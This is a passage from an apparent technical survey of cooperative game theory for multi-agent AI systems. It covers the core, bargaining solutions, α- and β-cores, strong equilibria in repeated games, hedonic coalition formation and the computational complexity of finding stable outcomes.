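| **Agent 2** | 0, 3, 0 | 2.5, 2.5, 0 | 2, 2, 2 |
| **Agent 3** | 0, 0, 3 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | – |

Without an agreement, each agent favours itself and gets 3. In the Nash bargaining solution, agents 1 and 2 favour everyone two thirds of the time and favour each other the rest of the time, while agent 3 always favours itself. This gives the agents 4.33, 4.33 and 5.67, so all three gain, but agent 3 gains the most even though it does nothing for the others.

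Agents 1 and 2 can do better than under the Nash bargaining solution by always favouring each other. Each then gets 5, whatever agent 3 does, so the Nash bargaining solution is not in the core. An outcome of 5, 5 and 3 is in the core, but it leaves agent 3 no better off than without an agreement. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, another common way to select a bargain, is also outside the core, because it too gives the largest gain to agent 3.

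Payments between the agents would solve the problem here. If agents 1 and 2 always favoured everyone and agent 3 favoured itself, their payoffs would be 4, 4 and 7. Agent 3 could then pay 1 to each of the others, so that all three had 5. This division is in the core, because agents 1 and 2 can secure a total of only 10 together, agent 3 and either one of them can secure a total of only 7, and each agent can secure only 3 alone. It is also the Nash bargaining solution when payments are allowed.

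In another of Treutlein's examples, an agent benefits when the others fail to cooperate. Without an agreement, agents 1, 2 and 3 get payoffs of 5, 5 and 15. A compromise among all three can raise these to 6, 6 and 17. But agents 1 and 2 can get 8 each by pursuing a goal that only they share, which leaves agent 3 with 5. No stable outcome leaves all three at least as well off as without an agreement. A bargaining method that guarantees each agent at least its no-agreement payoff therefore selects an unstable outcome in this game.

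The Shapley value can also fall outside the core. Suppose a contract worth 120 requires an agent with a security credential and at least one of two identical helpers. The Shapley value gives 80 to the credentialed agent and 20 to each helper. The credentialed agent and one helper could leave and earn the full 120, which is 20 more than they receive together under this division. The only division in the core gives all 120 to the credentialed agent, since either helper can replace the other.

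This follows a general rule that Bachrach and colleagues state for games in which a group earns either the full prize or nothing. The core is nonempty only if at least one agent is indispensable, and every division in it gives the whole prize to the indispensable agents. An owner who wants to reward helpers more generously needs some way to stop smaller groups from taking the contract.

### Why redundant AI agents have no stable joint division

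Researchers who propose teams of AI agents now often describe them as coalitions, but they don't always check whether the groups would stay together. In *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems*, Eslami (2026) considers how to choose agents with different skills for a task. Each team S has a net score U(S), the quality of its work minus penalties for delay, risk and duplicated effort, and minus the cost of running each agent.

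The paper's main assumption is that U is submodular, meaning that an agent adds less to a team as the team grows. A second agent that checks code, for example, adds less than the first. Submodularity is the opposite of convexity, so, as Eslami correctly notes, the theorem about convex games doesn't apply. The paper leaves open whether the game has a core, except when U is additive, meaning that each agent contributes the same amount to every team.

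If an empty team scores 0, submodularity implies that the whole group scores no more than the sum of its members' individual scores. In a core division, each agent i must receive at least its score alone, U({i}), so the group's score must also be at least this sum. A core division can therefore exist only if the two amounts are equal.

If the whole group's score equals the sum of its members' individual scores, U must be additive, meaning that every coalition scores exactly the sum of what its members would score alone. For any coalition S, submodularity implies that the whole group scores at most the score of S plus the score of the remaining agents. Each of these two scores is at most the sum of its members' individual scores. If either were less than that sum, the whole group would score less than the sum for all the agents, contrary to the assumption. The whole group therefore has a core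 only when U is additive, which is the simple case that Eslami had already identified.

Suppose two agents score 0.6 each alone and 0.8 together. A division in the core would have to give each agent at least 0.6, or 1.2 in total, but they have only 0.8 to divide. Eslami proposes using Shapley values to assign credit and perhaps to set payments between providers. In this example, each agent's Shapley value is 0.4, less than it could earn alone. Eslami proves that in a submodular game, no agent's Shapley value exceeds what it would score alone. So unless the game is additive, paying agents their Shapley values gives at least one of them a reason to leave the group.

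Eslami's simulation has eight agents and 500 artificial tasks. An empty team scores 0, and every extra pair of agents adds a redundancy penalty. The game is therefore submodular but never additive, so its core is always empty. On average, the whole group scores 38.8% as much as the best team, which has about two members.

This is not a reason to reject the paper's method of choosing teams, which aims to select a few useful agents instead of employing all of them. An analyst should therefore test the arrangement that the operator plans to use. Bachrach and colleagues extend the core to agents that split into several teams, each of which divides its own earnings. The extended core requires that no coalition, including one with members from different teams, can earn more than its members receive in total.

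If there is enough work for each agent to have its own task, and each can earn something from it, working alone passes this test, because submodularity ensures that no group could earn more than its members earn separately. If there is only one task, two teams can't both be paid for it, so the analyst should include the client as another participant. No group earns anything without the client, and a group that includes the client earns the score of the best team it can form.

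The core of this larger game is never empty, because the client can keep the whole surplus after covering the agents' costs. Agents may also receive part of the surplus, but no agent can receive more than the group would lose if that agent left. An agent with a perfect substitute can therefore earn nothing beyond its costs.

A stable division of the joint gain is more likely when agents have complementary skills, but such agents may be harder to select. Eslami's method adds one agent at a time and stops when the next would cost more than it contributes. It achieves 99.6% of the best possible score when extra agents have diminishing returns, but as little as 66% when certain pairs earn a bonus for working together, because it evaluates agents separately rather than as pairs.

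### Checking a proposed network of agents

*Internet of Agentic AI* (Yang and Zhu, 2026) proposes a network in which organisations' agents form temporary teams. The organisation with a task recruits others that have the missing skills, and the team divides the reward. The paper calls the arrangement incentive compatible if each organisation gains at least as much as it would by leaving. It assumes only one task at a time, so it sets the gain from leaving to zero. The resulting condition checks whether each member covers its costs, but not whether a group could do better in a different team.

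In the paper's healthcare simulation, 40 organisations have random combinations of five skills, such as interpreting medical images and checking insurance coverage. The algorithm selects three organisations, whose work costs 4.51 and earns a reward of 8.25, leaving a surplus of 3.74. The organisation with the task covers two of the skills, the second member covers another two and the third covers the last one. No smaller group within the team can complete the task, so if these three were the only organisations, any division of the surplus that left no member with a loss would be in the core.

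The other 37 organisations change the result. Suppose the third member receives 1 of the surplus, and an outsider can do the same work at the same cost. The first two members could replace the third with the outsider and share the extra 1 among the new team, so the original division would not be in the core. It would still meet Yang and Zhu's condition, because the third member covers its costs.

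The organisation with the task belongs to every possible team, like the client in the single-task version of Eslami's game. Giving it the entire surplus is stable if no other team could earn more. But the algorithm may miss a team that could, because it looks for the team that needs the least effort and stops searching farther away once it finds one that can cover its costs. If a more distant team could produce a surplus of 5, the organisation with the task could keep 4 and share the remaining 1 among its new partners. All of them would gain, so no division of the original 3.74 would be stable.

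## How the core, strong equilibrium and Nash equilibrium relate

The characteristic function v(S) gives the amount a coalition S can earn by itself, assuming outsiders can't stop it, but in many games they can. If two firms' agents stop sharing data with a third, the third may block their requests or undercut their prices, so whether the two gain by leaving depends on how the third responds. Nash equilibrium and strong equilibrium assume that outsiders keep the same strategies, while the core is based only on what a coalition can get however outsiders respond.

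The core, strong equilibrium and Nash equilibrium are tests of the same form. An outcome passes if no coalition can bring about another outcome that all its members prefer. The tests differ in which coalitions count and in what a coalition can bring about. Aumann treated Nash equilibrium as one example of a core.

### α-effectiveness and β-effectiveness

Aumann gave two definitions of what a coalition S can secure in games with strategies. Let y be a list of payoffs, one for each member of S.

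- S is α-effective for y if it has a strategy that gives every member i at least yᵢ, whatever the outsiders do.
- S is β-effective for y if, for every strategy of the outsiders, it has a reply that gives every member i at least yᵢ.

Under the α definition, the coalition must commit to a strategy before it knows what the outsiders will do, while under the β definition it can wait until it knows their strategy, though not the outcome of any randomization in it. The coalition and the outsiders can each use correlated strategies.

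Aumann showed the difference with an example in which agents 1 and 2 form a pair and face agent 3. The pair can choose joint plan X or Y, and agent 3 can play left or right. The table gives the payoffs to agents 1 and 2.

| | Agent 3 plays left | Agent 3 plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Pair plays X** | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **Pair plays Y** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |

The pair is β-effective for a payoff of 0 each because it can answer left with Y and right with X. If agent 3 plays left with probability q, the pair can play X with probability 1 − q. The two cells with non-zero payoffs are then equally likely, so each member's gain and loss cancel in expectation.

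But the pair is not α-effective for a payoff of 0 each. Every strategy the pair can choose uses X, Y or both. If it ever uses X, agent 2 expects a loss when agent 3 plays left, and if it ever uses Y, agent 1 expects a loss when agent 3 plays right.

If agents 1 and 2 could pay each other, this difficulty would disappear, because their payoffs add up to zero in every cell and the winner could compensate the loser. The same is true of any finite game with transferable payoff. Only the coalition's total payoff matters in such a game, and von Neumann's minimax theorem for two-player games implies that the coalition can secure the same total whether it commits first or replies. That is why a single number v(S) was enough in the previous section. The theorem also makes the two definitions equivalent for a single agent, and they are equivalent for the group of all agents because it has no outsiders.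 They can therefore differ only for a coalition of two or more agents that faces at least one outsider.

The α-core is the set of feasible payoff lists x for which no coalition is α-effective for a list that gives every member of the coalition more than x does. The β-core is defined the same way, with β-effectiveness in place of α-effectiveness.

A small addition to Aumann's example makes the two cores differ. Suppose agents 1 and 2 each name a plan. If they name the same plan, they play it and agent 3 gets nothing. Otherwise, agents 1 and 2 get −0.1 each and agent 3 gets 5. Under the proposal, agents 1 and 2 never name the same plan.

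This proposal is not in the β-core, because the pair can always reply to agent 3 in a way that gives both members 0. It is in the α-core. If the pair commits to a strategy that uses X at least as often as Y, agent 3 can play left, and agent 2 then expects −0.5 or less whenever the names match. If Y is more common, agent 3 can do the same to agent 1 by playing right. Neither agent 1 nor agent 2 can secure more than −0.1 alone, and no coalition that includes agent 3 can give agent 3 more than 5.

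### How the tests are nested

Every strong equilibrium that withstands correlated deviations has payoffs in the β-core. To prove this, let s be such an equilibrium with payoffs x, and suppose that x is not in the β-core. Then some coalition S is β-effective for a list y that gives each of its members more than x does. So for every strategy the outsiders could use, including the one they use in s, S has a reply that gives each member i at least yᵢ. If the outsiders kept their strategy in s and S switched to its reply, all members of S would gain, so s would not be such an equilibrium.

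The β-core in turn lies inside the α-core. If a coalition is α-effective for y, it has one strategy that secures y whatever the other players do. It can use that strategy as its reply to anything they play, so it is also β-effective for y. Therefore, if no coalition has an objection to an outcome under the β definition, none has one under the α definition.

The condition about correlated deviations is necessary. In the earlier game where both agents get 2 by playing z, a shared coin could give them 2.5 each. Playing z is a strong equilibrium if the agents can only toss private coins, but its payoffs are outside the β-core, which allows coalitions to share a coin.

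Because of these inclusions, a proposal fails all the group tests in this section if some coalition can secure more for all its members whatever the outsiders do. The analyst then doesn't need to predict the outsiders' response. In the three-agent protocol game, for example, any two agents can secure 3 each by adopting J, so "everyone keeps O" is outside the α-core.

### Mutual cooperation and mutual defection

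The inclusions don't hold in the other direction, and an outcome can be a Nash equilibrium without being in the core, or the reverse. In the downloading game, an agent alone can secure only its threat point of 0.2, while the pair can choose any outcome. The core therefore contains the Pareto-efficient outcomes in which each agent gets at least 0.2. With only two agents, the α-core and the β-core are the same.

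| Outcome | Payoffs to A and B | Nash equilibrium | Strong equilibrium | α-core and β-core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.6, 0.6 | No, either gains by defecting | No | Yes |
| Both defect | 0.2, 0.2 | Yes | No, both gain by cooperating | No, both gain by cooperating |
| A defects, B cooperates | 1, 0 | No, B gains by defecting | No | No, B can secure 0.2 |
| A cooperates, B defects | 0, 1 | No, A gains by defecting | No | No, A can secure 0.2 |
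| A cooperates, B defects half the time | 0.3, 0.8 | No, either gains by always defecting | No | Yes |

The Nash and core tests give different results for mutual cooperation because they differ in what B can do when A defects. In the Nash test, B keeps cooperating, so A gets 1. In the core test, B may defect too, so A is guaranteed only 0.2. The Nash test is right if each agent makes a single hidden choice. The core test is more suitable if the agents have a contract that releases B as soon as A breaks it.

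With two agents, any Nash equilibrium whose payoffs are in the core is a strong equilibrium under correlated deviations, but with three agents it may not be. In a variant of Halpern's game, each of three players chooses 0 or 1. If exactly two players choose 1, they get 2 each and the third gets nothing. If all three choose 0, each gets 1.5 (1 in the original game). All other outcomes pay nothing. All three choosing 0 is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who switches alone gets nothing. It is not a strong equilibrium, because two players who switch together get 2 each.

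But the payoffs of 1.5 are in the β-core. The third player can respond to the pair by choosing 1 as well. The pair's total is then at most 2, so its members can't both get more than 1.5. The third player loses nothing by responding this way, since it gets nothing anyway once the other two have switched. All three together can't improve on a total of 4.5, and the other two can hold any single player to zero. The arrangement's stability therefore depends on whether the third player can see the switch and react before payoffs are final.

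### Aumann's theorem on repeated games

Aumann considered it reasonable to assume that outsiders' strategies stay fixed when agents play a game only once. If they play it many times, a coalition may give up an immediate gain for fear of retaliation. He therefore studied the supergame, in which the game is repeated infinitely and an agent's payoff is its long-run average per round. He proved that the β-core of the original game is exactly the set of payoffs to strong equilibria of the supergame.

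In the repeated game, the test for strong equilibrium still holds outsiders' strategies fixed. But a strategy there is a plan for every round, so it can include retaliation.

A two-player game from Aumann (1960), in *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information*, illustrates how this works.

| | Agent 2 plays left | Agent 2 plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays left** | 6, 0 | 0, 6 |
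| **Agent 1 plays right** | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |

The game has no strong equilibrium when it is played once. Whenever agent 1 is likely to play left, agent 2 prefers to play right, so agent 1 plays right, and agent 1 gets 2 while agent 2 gets 1. Both would do better if agent 1 played left and agent 2 tossed a coin, because each would then get 3 on average.

In the repeated game, agent 1 can play left in every round while agent 2 alternates between left and right, which gives each an average of 3. If agent 2 starts playing right every time, agent 1 can play right from then on and hold agent 2 to 1. If agent 1 starts playing right in the rounds that favour agent 2, agent 2 can play right in every round and hold agent 1 to 2. They can't both get more than 3, because the two payoffs in a cell never add up to more than 6. Neither agent alone nor the pair can gain, so this is a strong equilibrium of the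 repeated game.

The general argument works the same way. For any payoffs in the β-core, the agents follow a schedule of play that produces those payoffs on average. If a coalition departs from the schedule, the outsiders switch permanently to a strategy that keeps the coalition's members from all doing better. Such a strategy must exist, because if the coalition had a reply to every outsider strategy that made all its members better off, the payoffs would not be in the β-core. Any gains the coalition makes before the outsiders react don't affect its members' long-run average payoffs.

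Conversely, suppose the payoffs are outside the β-core. Then some coalition can answer anything the outsiders do in a round with a reply that gives all its members more. Strong equilibrium takes the outsiders' plans as given, so the coalition can work out their strategy for each round, including any retaliation, and choose its reply accordingly. This is why the theorem concerns the β-core and not the α-core, and why Aumann suggested that β-effectiveness might prove the more significant concept.

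The theorem requires agents to be so patient that no finite number of bad rounds matters to them. They must also notice a deviation and know who took part, because the right retaliation depends on which coalition deviated. An agent that can return under a new name, or deviate without leaving a trace, escapes retaliation.

Retaliation may also hurt the agents that carry it out, so they might not go through with it. *Strong perfect equilibrium in supergames* (1980) therefore requires the plan to be a strong equilibrium after every possible history, including those in which retaliation has begun. When agents care only about long-run averages and coalitions can't use shared randomness, this requirement doesn't change the set of possible payoffs. It can matter under the overtaking criterion, which compares running totals and so counts gains that a long-run average ignores.

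### Impatient agents and temporary coalitions

Aumann's test lets a coalition commit to a new plan for all future rounds. *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (Ali and Liu, 2019) instead assumes that coalitions can agree only on what to do in the current round. It also assumes that agents discount the future, so a payoff one round later is worth δ times the same payoff now, where δ is less than 1. A plan is a perfect coalitional equilibrium if, after every history, no coalition can benefit all its members by changing its behaviour for one round, given what the plan prescribes afterwards.

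This test rules out grim trigger, a familiar way of sustaining cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Under grim trigger, both agents cooperate until someone defects, and then both defect forever. In the downloading game, this deters a single agent from defecting if δ is at least one half. But once the punishment has begun, each agent gets 0.2, and both would gain by cooperating for a round. The threat to defect forever is therefore not credible against the pair.

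A punishment that hurts only one agent avoids this problem. Suppose that after A defects, A must cooperate for one round while B defects, and then both cooperate again. By defecting, A gets 1 and then 0 instead of 0.6 twice, so it gains nothing if δ is at least two thirds. If A defects in the punishment round, the punishment starts again. The pair won't agree to skip it, because B gets 1 in that round and would get only 0.6 from mutual cooperation. If both defect at the same time, either one can be punished.

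Ali and Liu generalise this into a scapegoat scheme. A coalition acts only if every member agrees, so the plan needs to make the deviation unattractive to just one of them. If a coalition deviates, the plan punishes one designated member, the scapegoat, as if it had deviated alone. As a result, when agents are patient enough and no two of them have perfectly aligned payoffs, deterring coalitions is no harder than deterring individuals. Even inefficient outcomes, such as 0.3 each in the downloading game, can then be sustained. Such outcomes would fail Aumann's test, because the pair could commit to cooperating forever.

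Two agents' payoffs are perfectly aligned if they always rise and fall together, for example because an owner scores both agents on their combined result. No plan can punish one agent without punishing the other, so the pair behaves like a single player.

Secret payments can have a similar effect. In one of Ali and Liu's examples, a firm can buy up to ten units of a good, each worth $1 to it, from either of two suppliers that have no costs. In a single round, the firm gets the whole $10 in the core, since it can threaten to buy everything from the other supplier. With repeated play and δ = 2/3, the suppliers can get $3 each and leave the firm $4. If a private deal leaves the firm with less than $4 that round, play continues as before, since the firm has no reason to make such a deal. After any other private deal, play switches permanently to the single-round core outcome. The supplier in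 that deal gets at most $6 once and nothing afterwards, which averages at most $2 per round after discounting, less than the $3 it would otherwise get.

This plan works only if everyone can see how the firm and the supplier divide the money. If the payment is secret, the firm can give the supplier the whole $10 in the first round and keep everything from then on. The supplier's discounted average is then $3.33 and the firm's is $6.67, so both gain. Ali and Liu prove that no other plan can protect the suppliers in this case, and the only stable outcome is the core of the single round. In a market where software agents can pay each other privately, repeated dealing may therefore do little to change the division that the core predicts.

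### When the α-core is not empty

The β-core is often empty. *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information* notes that some games have no payoffs in the β-core, so they have no strong equilibrium even when repeated infinitely. Objections are harder to make under the α definition, so the α-core contains more outcomes.

Scarf (1971), in *On the Existence of a Cooperative Solution*, gave conditions that guarantee the α-core is non-empty. Martins-da-Rocha and Yannelis (2025), in *Non-emptiness of the alpha-core*, state these conditions as continuous and quasi-concave payoffs, plus the usual requirement that each agent's set of choices be convex and compact. Quasi-concavity means that if the agents adopt the average of two joint strategies, each agent gets at least as much as it would under whichever of the two is worse for it.

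The earlier game in which two agents contribute computing power to each other meets these conditions. When each agent can contribute anything from 0 to 2, the game has no strong equilibrium, but contributing one half each is in the α-core. This is because it gives each agent 1.25, while an agent alone can secure only 1 and the pair can't raise both payoffs above 1.25.

Games with a few separate options usually fail the averaging condition, even if agents can randomise. Suppose two agents choose between two options, and each gets 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Each gets 1 if both choose the first option or both choose the second. In the average of these two joint strategies, each agent tosses a private coin and has an expected payoff of only 0.5.

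Scarf's theorem therefore gives no guarantee for such games, and the α-core may be empty. It is empty in the earlier game from Moreno and Wooders, where any two agents can secure 3 for one of them and 2 for the other, but the total for all three never exceeds 5. Under any proposal, some agent gets less than 2 and at least one of the others gets less than 3. Together, these two can secure 2 for the first and 3 for the second, whatever the third agent does.

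The result also depends on how freely outsiders can respond. In a market, the traders left behind can't use more goods than they own, which limits the harm they can do. Martins-da-Rocha and Yannelis describe a version of the α-core with this limit. This version is never empty in a standard exchange economy with two traders, but it can be empty with three. They prove existence for a version that gives outsiders somewhat more freedom.

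### Bargaining games that lead to the core

The usual argument for the core is that any group that can do better will bargain its way to a separate deal, but the definition of the core includes no offers or replies. In their discussion paper *A Noncooperative View of Coalition Formation and the Core*, Perry and Reny (1992) argue that the core would lose much of its appeal if no game of offers and counteroffers led to it. Their 1994 published version provides such a game for transferable payoffs. Time in the game is continuous, so agents can always reject a proposal outside the core before it takes effect.

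Moldovanu (1992), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria and the Core in Three-Player Games*, studied a more explicit procedure. One agent proposes a coalition and a division of its earnings, and names a member to respond. If that member accepts, it names the next member to respond, and the coalition forms once all have accepted. Any agent that rejects the proposal makes the next proposal. The game ends when a coalition forms, and agents outside it get nothing.

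Moldovanu assumed that agents use the same strategy whenever they face the same situation, because otherwise almost any division could be an equilibrium. Each agent then has a standing demand, the payoff it expects when it makes the offer. Ordinary Nash equilibria of this game can lie outside the core. Suppose three agents can earn 120 together and any pair can earn 70, and agents 1, 2 and 3 demand 60, 10 and 60. If agent 1 moves first, it forms a pair with agent 2, and agent 3 gets nothing. This is a Nash equilibrium because no agent can do better by changing its strategy alone.

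Agents 2 and 3 can both gain by deviating together. If agent 3 lowers its demand to 55, agent 2 can reject agent 1's offer and take 15 from a deal with agent 3. Neither has reason to back out, so the equilibrium is not coalition-proof.

For transferable payoffs, Moldovanu's results imply that if the core is not empty, every coalition-proof equilibrium gives the agents their demands from a division in the core, except when an agent is indifferent between groups. Every division in the core also results from some coalition-proof equilibrium, and the equilibrium Moldovanu constructs is a strong equilibrium. If the core is empty, only two agents reach a deal. In the earlier example where each pair can earn 90, those two take 45 each and the third gets nothing.

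Small changes to the rules can break the link with the core. Platt (2008) examined Roger Lagunoff's 1994 game in *Spoilers, Blocking Coalitions, and the Core*. The agents start from an existing arrangement and take turns publicly proposing a coalition, once each. A coalition forms only if all its members make the same proposal. Agents outside it are then on their own. If no coalition forms, the existing arrangement stays in place. Lagunoff claimed that an arrangement could survive only if it was in the core.

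Platt found a counterexample with three agents that currently get 1, 4 and 1. An agent alone gets nothing. Agents 1 and 3 could form a pair and get 2 each, so the arrangement is not in the core. But agents 2 and 3 could form a pair and get 3 each. If agent 1 proposed a pair with agent 3, agent 2 would risk being left with nothing, so it would offer agent 3 that better deal. Agent 3 would accept, and agent 1 would get nothing. Agent 1 foresees this and keeps the current arrangement.

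Agent 2 doesn't have to carry out its counteroffer, since the prospect of it is enough. Platt concludes that a bargaining procedure can produce every core outcome and nothing else only if its rules either limit what outsiders can do about a proposed coalition or protect those outsiders from harm when the coalition leaves. If an operator lets every agent see and answer every offer, outcomes outside the core may persist.

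### Choosing a group

In some systems, agents mainly decide whom to work with. A hedonic game models this situation by assuming that an agent's payoff depends only on who else is in its group. An outcome is a partition, which places every agent in exactly one group.

A partition of the agents into groups is Nash-stable if no agent gains by moving alone to another group or leaving to work by itself. Under this definition, an agent needs no permission to join a group (Hasan, Gorce and Altman, 2014, *On the Nash Stability in Hedonic Coalition Formation Games*). A partition is core-stable if no set of agents would all gain by forming a new group of their own. A game with three agents shows that neither property implies the other.

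| Group | Payoff to each member |
|---|---|
| Any agent alone | 0 |
| Agents 1 and 2 | 2 |
| Agent 3 with one other agent | 0 |
| All three agents | 1 |

If all three work together, nobody gains by leaving alone, so the partition is Nash-stable. It is not core-stable, because agents 1 and 2 would each get 2 by leaving together.

If agents 1 and 2 work together and agent 3 works alone, the partition is core-stable, because agents 1 and 2 already have their highest payoff and agent 3 can't form a better group without one of them. It is not Nash-stable, because agent 3 would gain by joining the pair, even though this would lower the others' payoffs to 1. Individual stability is a weaker standard that suits groups that can refuse new members. It counts a move only if no member of the receiving group would lose from it, so it excludes agent 3's move.

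Sometimes only one kind of stability is possible. Hasan and colleagues consider groups that divide their surplus equally, where the surplus is what a group earns beyond what its members would earn alone. With two or three agents, some partition is always Nash-stable, but with four there may be none. In their example, agent 1 produces a surplus of 0.86 to 0.90 with any one of the others, but only 0.24 to 0.28 with any two, and groups without agent 1 earn less than their members would alone. Whenever agent 1 is in a pair, a third agent wants to join. Once it does, agent 1 gains by leaving to pair with the fourth agent.

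In the same game, the partition in which agents 1 and 3 form a pair and the others work alone is core-stable, because agents 1 and 3 are each in their favourite group. Hasan and colleagues prove that a Nash-stable partition can always be arranged if groups may distribute less than they earn.

The reverse can happen too. Ali and Liu describe three people, Ann, Bella and Carol, who want to share a room for two.

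| | With Ann | With Bella | With Carol | Alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann's payoff** | – | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Bella's payoff** | 2 | – | 3 | 1 |
| **Carol's payoff** | 3 | 2 | – | 1 |

No partition is core-stable. If Ann and Bella share, Bella and Carol would both gain by sharing instead, and any other pair can be broken up in the same way. But suppose the room could hold all three, and each got 1.5 from sharing it. That arrangement would be Nash-stable, because anyone who left alone would get only 1, but any two of them would still gain by moving out together.

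If they choose roommates every month, even the room for two can have a stable arrangement. Ann and Bella share, and if Bella ever leaves Ann for Carol, Ann and Carol share from the next month on. Bella would then get 3 for one month and 1 afterwards instead of a steady 2, which is no better for her if δ is at least one half. The same rule keeps Ann and Carol together, because if Ann left Carol, she would be alone from the following month.

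## When nothing passes the test, or checking costs too much

The three roommates have no core-stable arrangement for a single month, and the Prisoner's Dilemma has no strong equilibrium. In a larger game, finding out whether any joint strategy passes the test can take too long to be practical. When none passes, an analyst can still look for the one that comes closest to passing, although that search can also be slow.

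### How hard it is to find a strong equilibrium

Computer scientists classify problems by how quickly the time or memory they require grows with n, the length of the input.

| Class | Problems in the class |
|---|---|
| P | A program can solve them in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of n |
| NP | When the answer is yes, a short piece of evidence lets a program confirm it in polynomial time |
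| Σ₂ᵖ | They ask whether some option survives every challenge, and a program can judge any one challenge in polynomial time |
| ∃ℝ | They amount to asking whether a set of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers |
| PSPACE | A program can solve them with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes |
| 2EXPTIME | A program can solve them in doubly exponential time, roughly 2^(2^n) steps |
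| 3EXPTIME | A program can solve them in triply exponential time, roughly 2^(2^(2^n)) steps |

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem, and most researchers believe none exists. Σ₂ᵖ, ∃ℝ and PSPACE all contain NP, so their complete problems are at least as hard as NP-complete problems.

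Checking a single proposal is comparatively easy. In *On the Verification and Computation of Strong Nash Equilibrium*, Gatti, Rocco and Sandholm (2017) proved that it takes polynomial time for any fixed number of agents, even if coalitions can randomise. If k members of a coalition can all gain by randomising, they can do so with at most k options each, so the method only needs to try small sets of options. It can still be slow, as the upper limit on its running time with three agents grows with the twelfth power of the number of options.

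Finding a strong equilibrium, or showing that there is none, is harder. Liu and colleagues credit Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm with proving in 2008 that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete even for two-player symmetric games, in which both players have the same options and face the same payoffs. A construction from the pair's 2002 paper, *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, shows why. It turns any logical formula into a game in which each player can, among other things, name a truth value for one of the formula's variables. If some assignment of truth values makes the formula true, the game has a Nash equilibrium in which both players name values from that assignment at random and get 1 each. The only other Nash equilibria pay both players 0.

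The two payoffs in this game never total more than 2, so the players can't both improve on 1, and an equilibrium that gives each player 1 is strong. An equilibrium that gives each player 0 is not strong, because both can get 1 by naming the same truth value. The game therefore has a strong equilibrium exactly when some assignment makes the formula true, and deciding whether such an assignment exists is a standard NP-complete problem.

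*On the Computational Complexity of Decision Problems about Multi-Player Nash Equilibria* (Berthelsen and Hansen, 2020) proved that the problem is ∃ℝ-complete with three or more players. Gatti and his co-authors had placed it in NP, reasoning that the equilibrium itself could serve as the short piece of evidence. But with three players, the probabilities in a strong equilibrium may be irrational numbers, which no finite string of digits can express exactly, and even rational ones may need exponentially many digits. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), a catalogue of such problems, reports that deciding whether a game has a Nash equilibrium that some coalition could upset is also ∃ℝ-hard, even for symmetric three-player games in which every payoff is 0 or 1.

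These results describe the worst case, and most games are easier. *On the complexity of strong Nash equilibrium* (Gatti, Rocco and Sandholm, 2013) traces the difficulty entirely to the rare strong equilibria in which agents randomise. After a small random change to the payoffs, any strong equilibrium is almost certain to be in pure strategies, which a program can find by searching the payoff table. *Strong Nash equilibria and mixed strategies* points out that a strong equilibrium is therefore easier to find than a Nash equilibrium after such a change, despite being harder to find in the worst case, because Nash equilibria apparently remain hard to find.

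With many agents, however, the payoff table itself is too large. For thirty agents with two strategies each, it has more than a billion cells. An analyst would instead describe such a game with a short program that calculates the payoffs. Gottlob, Greco and Scarcello (2011), in *Pure Nash Equilibria*, proved that deciding whether a game in this form has a strong equilibrium in pure strategies is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. This requires determining whether some joint strategy withstands every possible deviation by a coalition. If each agent's payoff depends on only a few others and these dependencies form no loops, a program can check a proposed joint strategy in polynomial time, but deciding whether any joint strategy would pass is still NP-complete.

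An incomplete search can still reject a proposal, because a single profitable deviation is enough, but it can't approve one.

### Agents with goals over unlimited time

Some software agents run indefinitely. One may aim to answer every request eventually, and another to keep a server from ever going offline. *Cooperative Concurrent Games* (Gutierrez, Kowara and colleagues, 2023) models such agents as moving forever through a finite set of states. In each round, the agents' actions determine the next state. Each agent either achieves its goal or doesn't, and the goal is written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events.

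Their main test is a version of the α-core. A coalition has an objection if all its members are missing their goals and they have a joint strategy that achieves all these goals whatever the outsiders do.

Some joint strategy always passes this test. From any starting joint strategy, a coalition with an objection can switch to the strategy that guarantees its goals. Its members then succeed whatever anyone else does, so they never take part in a later objection. Each further objection adds new agents to those with guaranteed success, so the process ends after finitely many steps.

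A stable outcome always exists, but checking stability can be extremely slow. The easiest problem, deciding whether one particular deviation would work, is PSPACE-complete. The analyst treats the coalition's new strategy as part of the environment and checks whether the outsiders, acting as one player, could make any member miss its goal. Deciding whether any coalition has an objection to a proposal is 2EXPTIME-complete with two or more agents, because the analyst has to search for a strategy that beats every possible response. Deciding whether some stable outcome, or every stable outcome, has a given property, such as the server staying online, is also 2EXPTIME-complete.

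For n = 5, 2^(2^n) is about 4 billion, and for n = 6 it is about 18 billion billion. These are worst-case figures, and small systems can be manageable. Gutierrez and colleagues point out that MCMAS, an existing verification program, supports the kind of logical check their test needs. But no method can be fast in every case, because mathematicians have proved that 2EXPTIME-complete problems can't be solved in polynomial time.

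The researchers also study a version in which outsiders punish a deviation only if everyone who originally achieved their goal still achieves it. Their method for deciding which properties the stable outcomes have takes triply exponential time, though they don't prove that a faster method is impossible. With two or three agents, this version always has a stable outcome, but the researchers used a computer search through small games to find a four-agent game without one.

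A stable outcome is also not guaranteed when agents care about their average payoff per round instead of a goal they either achieve or miss. Gutierrez and colleagues give a three-agent game that can settle permanently in one of three states, with payoffs of (2, 1, 0), (0, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 2). In each state, two agents can both gain by forcing a move to the next one, or from the third back to the first, so the core is empty.

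### The joint strategy that leaves the least to gain

When no joint strategy passes the test, the analyst can look for the one that gives coalitions the least to gain from deviating, much as the least core does for payoff divisions. Liu and colleagues call their version the Minimum Average-Strong Equilibrium, or MASE. It is a correlated strategy, so a shared device draws a cell of the payoff table at random and sends each agent its action.

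Let π(a) be the probability that the device picks cell a. Suppose a coalition S ignores the device and its members play the fixed combination of pure strategies rₛ, while the outsiders still follow their instructions. The average gain per member is

G(S, rₛ) = (1/|S|) Σᵢ Σₐ π(a) [uᵢ(rₛ, a₋ₛ) − uᵢ(a)],

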